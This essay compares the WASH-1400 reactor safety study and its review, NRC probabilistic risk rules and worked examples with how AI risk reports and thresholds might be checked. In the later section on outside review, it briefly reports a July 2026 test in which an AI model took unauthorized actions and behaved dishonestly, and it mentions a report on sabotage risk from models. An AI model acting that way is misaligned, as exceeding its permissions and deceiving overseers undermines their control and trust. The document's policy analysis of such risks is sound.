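Not all the critics opposed nuclear power. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the Atomic Energy Commission's own director of regulation, agreed that the risk was very low but found parts of the consequence calculation optimistic. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried about how people would use the results. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting record shows that the EPA wanted the Commission to control the study's use closely and document misuse quickly. The Commission might have avoided a good deal of trouble if it had followed that advice, first of all in its own press release.

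Outside reviewers later checked some of the team's replies and found them weak:

- To defend fault trees, the team had printed a graph of 50 cases in which predicted failure rates came within a factor of four of observed ones. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the cases were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part with a known record. They showed little about whether the method works for a reactor.
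- Critics had asked about contaminated groundwater. The team replied that strontium reaching a small river would stay well below the legal limit. The team's own numbers imply 100 curies a day flowing into about 32 billion liters of water, or 3 billionths of a curie per liter, which was ten times the limit at the time.
- Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label its graphs "early fatalities", and to mark where the curves for other disasters passed from experience to extrapolation. It did neither.

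One company told the reviewers that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version. That count may be too high, because in its own breakdown the company credits the team with adequate answers or revisions for 18 of the 45, which would leave 27.

### The quality assurance files

The most serious accusation came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power. Its executive director, Daniel Ford, told the reviewers that the final study's omission of a long section on quality assurance was deliberate dishonesty. Quality assurance means the checks meant to ensure that a plant's builders follow the design, and the group's 1977 critique concentrated on it. The group had obtained memos in which E. Gilbert, a member of Rasmussen's team, set out two ways to cover the subject. The team could collect only evidence that the checks worked,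 or it could examine the defects that government inspectors had found.

Lewis and colleagues interviewed Gilbert and searched the files. They rejected the charge as "without merit", noting that Gilbert had recommended the second approach, but said the team should never have seriously considered the first. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, dissociated himself from this part of the report in a footnote that gives no reason.

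The files leave room for doubt. The second approach was the more honest way to investigate, but Gilbert preferred it partly because he hoped it would show that inspectors had caught and fixed every major defect, a conclusion he had already written down. The team said it had dropped the section because it wasn't relevant to the task, but Gilbert gave the reviewers a different reason. He thought the material reflected well on the inspectors, but that opponents could easily have misused it "in damaging ways", so Rasmussen and Levine had been right to omit it. Even if nobody lied, this was a bad reason, because critics can't be expected to trust the rest of a study that leaves out accurate information because they might quote it.

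### A review that Congress asked for

Representative Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, held hearings on WASH-1400 in June 1976. The following March he asked the NRC to appoint a group, including critics from outside the agency, to write a new executive summary. He thought the existing one misled people about how certain and comprehensive the study was.

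The Commission refused. Its chairman, Marcus Rowden, replied that the summary expressed its authors' views, which a second summary by other people would not change. Instead, he offered a review of the method and of the comments on the study. Udall gave way on the summary but insisted that the reviewers say clearly what the study did and didn't show about reactor safety.

The way the Commission chose the reviewers looks poor on paper. Saul Levine, who had managed WASH-1400 day to day, was by then the Commission's director of research. He asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead the group, and the two redrafted its charter and drew up the list of members. The seven reviewers included von Hippel, who had publicly criticized the study, and Herbert Kouts, who had run reactor safety research for the Atomic Energy Commission. Others came from the Environmental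 Protection Agency and the utilities' research institute. A month before the group reported, Robert Budnitz, another member, became Levine's deputy.

Lewis had anticipated the problem and defended Budnitz in a letter to the Commission. He wrote that almost every member had some connection a suspicious person could object to, and he rejected the idea that only people with no experience of a subject are credible. He wanted the group to be balanced as a whole. He had also warned Udall that the outcome might not support anyone's views, including his own.

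The group met 12 times between August 1977 and September 1978 and heard from the industry, the NRC's staff and the critics. Its report was much tougher than one might expect from a panel that the study's manager had helped select. Lewis credited the commissioners with never trying to influence the group. The members also had access to the files, disagreed with one another from the start, and could publish their conclusions. Those conditions seem to have mattered more than who chose the members.

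Lewis and colleagues called the study's method sound and the work honest. Their technical objections concerned shared causes of failure, omitted accidents and error bands that were too narrow. They were nearly as critical of the presentation of its results and the response to criticism.

The reviewers found it extremely hard to follow any calculation all the way through. The report had no index or continuous page numbers, and readers had to go back and forth between its appendices without ever quite finding the answer. About 30 pages on shared causes of failure appeared twice, word for word, and a third part of the study referred readers to both copies. These faults mattered because specialists can't judge whether a number is right without knowing how the team got it.

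The reviewers also judged the peer review inadequate. The team had allowed little time between the draft and the final version, and the reactor industry employed many of the people qualified to check the work. Useful comments were also lost among the many political ones. The reviewers blamed both sides for this, since the team had itself strayed into the question of whether the risk was acceptable. They described part of the NRC's staff as defensive, and at worst as having a "siege mentality". They had some sympathy, since the staff faced irrational attacks as well as rational ones, but thought it should learn to tell them apart.

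The reviewers found the executive summary's tone "soothing" and called the summary a poor description of the study. It served as a statement to the public, and they thought the Commission should have published any such comparison separately.

The reviewers endorsed the method, with one dissent. In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that it could reliably show core melts to be much rarer than experience could show.

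### What the Commission withdrew and what it kept

In its response on January 18, 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it "withdraws any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary." It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and stopped treating the study's figure for the total risk of accidents as reliable.

The Commission still told its staff to use parts of the study wherever the data were good enough, and said that it "supports the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking." Its detailed instructions allowed staff to use the study's probabilities to compare one design or accident with another, but not as the main basis for any decision. Anyone who compared reactors with other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it was to be confident in probabilities far lower than experience could confirm.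 Von Hippel, one of the reviewers, had raised this objection in a footnote four months earlier. The Commission would also send out the study only together with the Lewis report.

Reliance on WASH-1400 seems to have done little practical damage to past decisions. In December 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff searched for regulatory decisions that relied on the study and found many mentions but only three cases that needed another look. But it also found that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly described the uncertainty. At least one employee, D. L. Basdekas, argued that reliance on the study had led to faulty decisions and misled Congress. The staff was also examining its own work, so its count of three deserves some caution.

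The newspapers paid little attention to the parts of the study that the Commission still supported. The New York Times used the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". In a letter that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) has since released, the agency told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 but had accepted the Lewis report. The agency had promoted the study's overall risk estimate for three years, so it had little reason to complain when people thought that dropping the estimate meant rejecting the whole study.

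Besides publicizing WASH-1400's least reliable result, the NRC had neglected some of its best ones. The study had identified small leaks and human errors as important causes of core melts, but Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the agency's research nor its rules gave them enough attention. Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a small leak and a series of human errors led to the core melt at Three Mile Island.

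### Can an outsider check an AI risk report?

The failures of WASH-1400 suggest that the most basic test of an AI developer's risk report is whether a competent outsider can retrace its reasoning. SaferAI's cyberattack models do fairly well, because a reader can see the factors, how they combine and some of the weak assumptions, such as setting unlisted routes to zero. Company reports are usually harder to check because they state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, published in October 2025, concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, the outside evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Readers can follow such an argument and object to a step in it, but they can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a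 million, so they can't say how much a mistake would change the estimate.

Nuclear analysts have not fully solved this problem either. When the Union of Concerned Scientists later criticized the risk studies of individual plants, it relied on summaries because the full studies weren't available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee acknowledged this in a letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, and urged the agency to make the studies easier to obtain.

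AI companies mostly choose their own reviewers. The Lewis group's example suggests that this needn't ruin a review, but its members could publish whatever they concluded. AI evaluators don't always have that freedom. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't know what the report would have contained without the approval requirement.

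The July 2026 hacking incident received something closer to a proper check, because two organizations with different interests published accounts of it. The UK AI Security Institute had run the test, and Anthropic had built the model responsible for most of the unauthorized actions. Each had something to be embarrassed about and a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Anthropic was candid, calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But both were explaining an event that was already public, and it is harder to be so candid about a danger that nobody else has noticed.

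A reviewer should also compare the summary with the body of the report before publication. Udall's complaint concerned a 12-page summary of a report that ran to thousands of pages, and the Commission never replaced it. The same could easily happen with AI. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send their full risk reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. If the outside reviewer has checked only the full report, nobody independent has checked the summary that the public will read.

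### Who gains from a low number

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power while it paid for WASH-1400, and it wanted the results partly to advise Congress on extending the industry's accident insurance law, so a low estimate suited it. An AI developer has a more direct interest in a low estimate, since a high one could delay a product it has spent heavily to build. But some companies may also gain from sounding worried, if that makes their models seem powerful or brings in rules that hurt competitors. So a reader can't correct a company's estimate simply by raising it.

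People inside a company may know how this pressure works. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Neither statement shows whether any particular safety report was wrong. An outside reviewer could find out more by asking the people who wrote the drafts what changed and why, as the Lewis group did with Gilbert.

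Reviews of this kind may soon become routine. According to Reuters in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to set up internal safety teams. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

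An auditor without a standard can confirm that a company followed its own procedures, but not that the procedures were good. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC made US reactor owners calculate their own accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the results left out used fuel stored outside the reactor. An AI auditor could likewise approve a careful calculation that omits the main danger. It would help if the standards covered the risk estimates as well as the controls, and if someone other than the company could dismiss the auditor.

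### Dangerous details

There is a good case for keeping some of this material secret. WASH-1400 could publish its fault trees for Surry at fairly little risk, because a saboteur would still have had to get into the plant. A report on biological weapons might describe the steps at which an AI system helps most, and anyone with an internet connection could use that information. Even the probabilities alone can help attackers, who would know which safeguard to target if a developer revealed that one misses 30% of attacks and another misses 1%.

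But when a developer removes a page from a report, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to protect the public from terrorists or to protect itself from journalists. Gilbert was probably sincere in believing that the quality assurance material would be misused.

California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are sensible, but "trade secrets" is a broad category, and the justifications depend on the company's own judgment.

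The better arrangement is to let a few outsiders read everything and then say publicly whether the missing material changes the conclusion. They could report that one probability is based on three tests, or that two of the reviewers disagree with it, without revealing a recipe. For this to work, the company must not be able to veto what they say, and at least one of them should be someone who expected to find the report unconvincing. The NRC met the second condition in 1977 by appointing von Hippel.

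## Using an estimate to decide what is safe enough

Some decisions require a much more accurate risk estimate than others. An engineer may use the estimate to rank a system's weak points and repair the worst first. A regulator may use it to judge a proposed change by comparing the risk before and after, or may compare the total risk with a limit to decide whether the whole system is acceptable.

Ranking is the least demanding use, because the order survives if every input is wrong by the same factor. Judging a change takes more care, but the analyst doesn't need to know the total. Suppose the accidents in a model damage the core 50 times per million reactor-years, and the accidents missing from it do so 200 times. A new pump cuts the modeled figure to 40:

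(40 + 200) − (50 + 200) = −10

The missing accidents add 200 to the figure both before and after the improvement, so the analyst calculates the improvement correctly without knowing that they exist. But a regulator who compared the modeled 40 with a limit of 100 would accept a plant whose real figure is 240.

The missing accidents cancel only if the change leaves them alone. A new cable route can look harmless in a model that omits fire.

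Lewis and colleagues drew roughly this line in 1978. They wanted the NRC to rely far more on rankings when it chose research topics and enforcement priorities, but to use probabilities in regulation only for parts of a plant with adequate data. The NRC would have to judge case by case whether the data were adequate. Where data were thin, analysts could still map how accidents unfold and put bounds on them, but they should then admit the limits of their knowledge without "pressure to quantify" the rest. The reviewers also complained that people had used WASH-1400 to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, which is the use that needs the most accuracy.

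Ranking the sources of risk had already proved useful. WASH-1400 had identified a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, as a major contributor to the risk at pressurized water reactors. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it, and they did not need the exact probability of a core melt to do so.

### Safety goals and engineering rules

In 1986 the NRC defined an acceptable level of risk. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits cancer deaths caused by the plant to 0.1% of cancer deaths from other causes. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) reports that accidents killed 95,644 Americans in 1997, or about 1 in 2,800. The goal for prompt deaths therefore allowed a risk of about 1 in 2.8 million per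 year.

Checking this directly would mean modeling weather, evacuation and radiation doses around every plant, so the NRC mostly uses two substitutes that are easier to calculate. For the cancer risk, it uses core-damage frequency. For the risk of prompt death, it uses the frequency of large early releases, in which radioactivity escapes before people nearby can evacuate. Suppose such a release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years and would kill an average neighbor with probability 0.03. The neighbor's risk is then 0.00001 × 0.03, or about 1 in 3.3 million per year, just inside the goal.

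The goals limit the risk to each person living near a plant but don't limit how many people one accident could kill. A plant beside a city and a plant beside a village can pose the same risk to each neighbor, although an accident near the city would kill many more people.

Five years later the NRC's advisory committee, which now included Harold Lewis, wrote a letter complaining about how the staff used such numbers, reprinted in *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NRC, 1994). The committee said that bottom-line probabilities were among the weakest results of a PRA, but found staff members using them as thresholds for decisions. Some staff quoted core-damage probabilities to three significant figures, when even the first figure was rarely accurate enough to rely on heavily. In a later survey, about half of the staff who responded had less than a year's experience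 with methods such as fault trees.

The NRC settled its general policy in 1995. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) lists three conditions on the wider use of PRA: the methods and data must be good enough for the purpose, PRA must complement the older engineering rules, and it must support defense in depth.

The older rules, like the early lists of "credible" accidents, cover only a fixed set of accidents, and PRA adds many more and ranks them. Defense in depth means having several layers of protection, from sturdy design to emergency evacuation, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. It can work even if nobody predicted the accident, so it is the best available protection against scenarios missing from a PRA. For example, a containment building can hold radioactivity from a meltdown that no analyst listed.

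### Small increases in risk

Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies this policy to plant owners who want to change their equipment or procedures. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998 and revised it in 2018. A change has to comply with existing regulations unless the owner requests an exemption. It also has to preserve defense in depth and safety margins, add little or no risk, and come with a plan to monitor the results.

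The guide gives numbers only for the added risk:

| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | The change meets the condition on added risk |
| Less than 1 in 1 million | The NRC considers it without requiring a total for the plant |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
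| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC doesn't normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The NRC calls all these limits "indicative values only" and says it deliberately blurred the lines between the bands. It lets owners add only a little risk, even when a larger increase would still leave the minimum level of protection that the law requires, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up.

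*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, says the United States requires operators to show a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000. The guide is less strict than that, since owners don't have to follow it and it uses the figure to sort requests for changes. The paper gives a stricter French limit of 1 in 100,000. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers and require operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit.

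### One change, worked through

In an invented example, the owner of a plant with two emergency diesel generators asks permission to take one out of service for an extra 14 days a year, for maintenance while the reactor is running. The plant loses outside power an average of 0.04 times a year, and in one of every ten losses, power doesn't return in time to prevent core damage unless a generator works. One generator on its own fails with probability 0.03, and both fail with probability 0.002, mostly from shared causes.

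- Core-damage rate with both generators available: 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 8 × 10⁻⁶ per year
- Core-damage rate with one out of service: 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year
- Increase from 14 extra days: (1.2 × 10⁻⁴ − 8 × 10⁻⁶) × 14/365 = 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The increase falls between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000, so the plant's total matters. If the total is 6 in 100,000, the change raises it to 6.4 in 100,000, which is below 1 in 10,000. If one in 20 of the added accidents causes a large early release, the increase in such releases is about 2 in 10 million. This is in the middle band for releases, so the owner must also show that the plant's total for releases is low enough.

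The owner then has to test the assumptions. If outside power fails to return in time in one case in four instead of one in ten, the increase becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the NRC wouldn't normally consider the request. The owner could then rent a portable generator for those 14 days. If it works four times in five, the increase drops to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ under the original assumption and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ under the pessimistic one. The NRC accepts such temporary equipment, but doesn't want owners to rely on it too much in place of permanent safeguards.

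Suppose also that the owner's model leaves out earthquakes. An earthquake can cut off outside power, and a plant with one generator is less able to cope, so the missing accidents don't cancel out. The owner would have to show that accidents caused by earthquakes add too little risk to change the answer. After approval, the owner would record how often the generators fail to start, since the whole calculation depends on the 0.03.

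Changes that are each acceptable can add up to a large one. Ten changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would all count as very small, but together they would add nearly 1 in 100,000. The guide therefore calls for owners to track the cumulative effect. AI companies need the same precaution if they compare each new model only with the models already available.

### The dispute of 2000

Two years after the guide appeared, David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused the NRC of letting plant owners use flawed estimates to cut safety margins. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, for example, the NRC had let the owner test certain valves every ten years instead of every two.

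Under the new schedule, a broken valve would go unnoticed for an average of five years instead of one, so it would be five times as likely to be broken in an emergency. That may be a good trade if the valve rarely breaks or matters little. But the owner also collects only a fifth as much evidence about how often it breaks.

Lochbaum had evidence that some of the failure rates were too low. One owner of boiling water reactors put the chance that a backup shutdown system would fail at 1 in 16,666. If that were true of all 35 such US reactors, routine tests should have found a failure once every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC files found three reports of a disabled system between December 1996 and August 1998, one of them from the same owner. At another plant, workers dismantling the reactor found that the system had been useless for at least 13 years.

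Lochbaum also objected to how estimates changed. The Watts Bar plant's first core-damage frequency was 1 in 3,030 per year, about three times the 1 in 10,000 that Lochbaum treated as the NRC's goal. The owner recalculated and got 1 in 12,500. Lochbaum thought the NRC should have stopped approving cuts until someone fixed the calculations. Lochbaum argued that without accurate probabilities, the only proper way to manage the risk is to take every possible precaution.

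The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee rejected most of this. It answered that decisions never rest on the estimate alone, because plant owners must also keep defense in depth and safety margins and monitor the results. It added that no society takes every possible precaution, and that PRA had led to new requirements, including automatic starting of the backup feedwater pumps and rules for plants that lose all electric power. The committee agreed that the field needed quality standards and that many studies covered fires and shutdowns poorly. It admitted that some PRAs were deficient, but doubted that anyone would use them for important decisions, because the NRC examined an estimate more closely the more a decision relied on it.

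One of the committee's replies is partly circular. Lochbaum had counted more than a thousand violations of safety requirements a year. The committee cited a study in which only about 8% of one type of violation mattered for safety in 1990, and 1% in 1998. But the study measured importance by the possible change in core-damage frequency, the kind of estimate Lochbaum distrusted.

The committee was right that waiting for accurate probabilities would mean waiting forever. It was less convincing about Watts Bar, where it explained that similar plants often differ in equipment and procedures. That doesn't explain why one plant's figure fell to a quarter of its first value. The new figure may well have been better. But when an owner's recalculation moves a total from above a limit to just below it, outsiders have good reason to ask whether the owner would have looked as hard for errors that made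 the total too low.

Lochbaum made his own mistake about the safety goals. He took 0.1% of all US accident deaths, about 95 a year, and concluded that the NRC would tolerate an accident that killed 100,000 people every thousand years or so. But the goal limits the risk to people living near a plant, not the total number of deaths nationwide.

### Proposed limits for AI

A risk threshold is a maximum acceptable probability of a stated amount of harm. Most AI proposals state the harm but not the probability. California's SB 53 covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, but it describes the probability only as a "material" risk. Touzet and colleagues want regulators to compare developers' estimates with limits set in advance, but deliberately leave the numbers to policymakers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, has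 suggested a limit of around 1 in 100 million per year for human extinction.

Nobody could show today that an AI system meets a limit that low. Ord and colleagues' argument implies that the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far larger than the calculated risk. Russell's figure is more useful for stating how much risk people should accept and for showing how far the evidence falls short.

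A usable limit also needs a time period and a unit. Suppose a regulator allows each AI model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With 50 such models in use, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 200 per year. The NRC has a similar problem with limits per reactor, but it decides how many reactors to license. AI developers can release as many models as they like, so a limit on the total risk from all models would probably protect the public better. Someone would then have to divide that limit among competing companies.

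The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* called unreliable estimates the main obstacle to risk thresholds and proposed using the thresholds indirectly. A company would use them to help choose its capability thresholds, then base its decisions mainly on capability tests. Risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly once estimates become more reliable. The paper also argued that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately set risk thresholds.

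An invented example shows how the conversion might work. A government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year would try, each with a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. A model that doubles each person's chance adds 1 in a million per person, or 1 in 10,000 across all 100, which is the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be the test score that experts associate with a doubling.

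Analysts can argue about how to convert the permitted risk into a capability threshold before any product launch depends on the answer. Just before release, the company then only has to run the test instead of estimating the model's risk. But the threshold is no more accurate than the risk estimate behind it. If 1,000 people would attempt an attack instead of the 100 assumed, a model at the threshold adds ten times the permitted risk and still passes the test. The company should publish the conversion along with the threshold, and repeat it when the number of attackers or the quality of defenses changes.

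### Why passing is harder than failing

Whether a limit works directly or indirectly, somebody has to show that the risk is below it. A model that omits some attacks gives only a lower bound on the risk. If its inputs are sound, it can show that a system exceeds the limit, but not that the system is below it. Suppose the limit is $100 million of expected damage a year. If the modeled attacks add up to $130 million, the system is over the limit whatever the model omits. If they add up to $60 million, the system is below the limit only if the omitted attacks add less than $40 million.

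Under the NRC's guide, an owner with an incomplete PRA has to argue that the risk it leaves out is small enough. The closer the modeled risk is to the limit, the more convincing that argument has to be. A reactor owner can often make the argument because the missing part is known, such as the risk from earthquakes or during shutdowns. An AI developer usually can't say what is missing, so it can't make the argument unless a physical or financial cap limits the harm by any route.

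A regulator must also decide how confident to be that a reactor meets a safety limit. Suppose the estimate of a reactor's core-damage frequency has a lognormal distribution, with a median of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile ten times higher. The mean is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is under a limit of 10⁻⁴, but there is still about a one in five chance that the true frequency is over the limit.

In its 1991 letter, the advisory committee suggested stating the confidence required and considering the consequences of a wrong decision. If wrongly approving a system is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, a regulator should approve only when the chance that it is over the limit is below 1%. If that chance is one in five, approval makes sense only if wrongly approving is less than four times as bad as wrongly refusing. For an AI catastrophe the ratio could be enormous, though refusing also does harm,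 such as delaying medicines. Choosing the ratio is a political decision, and giving a single "acceptable" probability tends to hide that choice.

### Fixed rules for the worst outcomes

Touzet and colleagues propose that AI developers rely less on total probabilities by combining fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for the remaining risks. They found this combination in all five fields they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations.

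A fixed rule is attractive because people can enforce it without agreeing on a probability. Countries can ban nerve gas, for example, without first estimating the damage it does each year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* by Jackson and colleagues connects the idea to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and antipersonnel mines.

But the nuclear rules don't provide the "deterministic guarantees" that Touzet and colleagues speak of. They can show only that a plant would survive a particular accident under particular assumptions. Fukushima had a fixed design height for tsunamis, for example, and the wave that hit it was higher. Fixed requirements also leave open which events count as unacceptable. If those are the events with more than a tiny probability of catastrophe, the analyst still needs to estimate the probability.

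Guarantees are even harder to give for current AI systems. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't prove how these models will behave, because they train them rather than design them part by part. They call for research into AI whose safety people can verify. That research is worth doing, but regulators writing rules this year can't assume it will succeed.

The proposal works better if the fixed rules apply to things people can inspect. An inspector can check whether a model is able to order DNA without a human's approval, much as a nuclear inspector can check that two sets of cables run through separate rooms. No test can establish that the model will never help anyone build a biological weapon. A rule requiring approval for DNA orders closes only one route, since a criminal might still use the model's advice and place the order personally. Probabilities can then help rank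 the remaining routes, which takes less accuracy than judging whether the whole system is safe enough.

### Should anyone estimate with data this poor?

Both approaches still call for some numbers, and many people think that AI risk estimates are too weak to be worth making. The case for making them anyway goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who releases a dangerous system has already made some judgment about how likely harm is.
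2. Putting a number on that judgment, and on each step behind it, exposes the assumptions.
3. Once the assumptions are visible, people can find out where they disagree.
4. When evidence arrives, people can correct the number.

So a poor estimate is better than none, as long as its authors explain it.

The opening premise is true of expensive decisions. If a company expects to gain $100 million from a release that could contribute to a $50 billion disaster, the release makes sense for society only if it raises the probability of that disaster by less than about 1 in 500. The company's decision depends on that figure, even though the company may never have thought about it. Cheap precautions can be justified without an estimate. Nobody needed a probability to know that workers shouldn't use a flame to look for air leaks next to electrical cables. Lewis and colleagues' advice against forced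 quantification fits these cases well.

The usual objection to putting a number on the judgment is false precision. The advisory committee wrote in its 1991 letter that "there is something mesmerizing about numbers", and a reader who would question "unlikely" may accept 0.0004 without question. Reporting a range and at most one significant figure helps, though the range can also be wrong, as it was in WASH-1400. A phrase like "very low", however, gives readers nothing definite to dispute. An unexplained number is little better, because numbers expose assumptions only if readers can trace the calculation. WASH-1400 was full of numbers, but its reviewers could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end.

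Breaking an estimate into parts is the best way to find the source of a disagreement. If one analyst puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, they might agree on the number of attackers and the quality of the safeguards, but differ by a factor of 100 on the chance that an amateur could carry out the laboratory work. An experiment could then test that step. But some people disagree about the structure of the whole problem, as the concerned and skeptical forecasters did. In that case, separate estimates for each step may only show that no single experiment would help settle the argument.

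Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems and AI, doubts that the parts of an AI estimate mean much. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argued that assessors must first define where and how a system will operate, because the same behavior can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. General tests of a general-purpose model's abilities can't establish that it is safe, because it lacks the defined use that a reactor has. Khlaaf also objects that AI developers have changed the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety", which can make weak evidence sound rigorous.

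The best reply to Khlaaf is to assess particular uses and scenarios, as SaferAI's ransomware model does by defining the attacker, the target and the harm. But much of Khlaaf's point still stands, because a collection of such models covers only some uses of an AI system and can't certify the system as a whole. These models are much more useful for ranking and comparison than for declaring a system safe.

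In a 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, Khlaaf also argued that AI companies and AI safety organizations were replacing the stricter limits that already apply to safety-critical and military systems with their own risk tolerances, and that decisions about acceptable deaths need democratic debate. This is a good argument against letting companies choose their own limits, but a legislature would still need estimates to know how much risk it was accepting. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power and several other dangerous industries, governments generally define acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet the standard.

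The most serious objection is to the premise about correction, because people correct numbers selectively. Once a company needs a figure below 1 in 10,000, its analysts will look harder for pessimistic assumptions to relax than for omissions. They needn't be dishonest, since each correction may be justified even when the selection is biased. Auditors can catch some of this, but they mostly see the calculations the company chose to make.

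A regulator could weaken the incentive by letting estimates count in only one direction. The advisory committee came across such a rule in 1991, in a proposal for renewing reactor licenses that let an owner use PRA to add an item to the list for review but never to remove one. The committee called this a "one-way sieve" and disliked it because another proposal let owners use PRA in both directions and the NRC had no consistent policy.

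The one-way rule is better suited to AI because an incomplete model can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. A developer's estimate could trigger extra safeguards or delay a release, but a low estimate couldn't excuse the developer from the fixed rules. One drawback is that useless safeguards would pile up, as they did in nuclear regulation, and somebody would eventually need a way to remove them, perhaps based on operating experience instead of a calculation. A developer would also have little to gain from making an estimate that could only count against it, so the law would have to require one.
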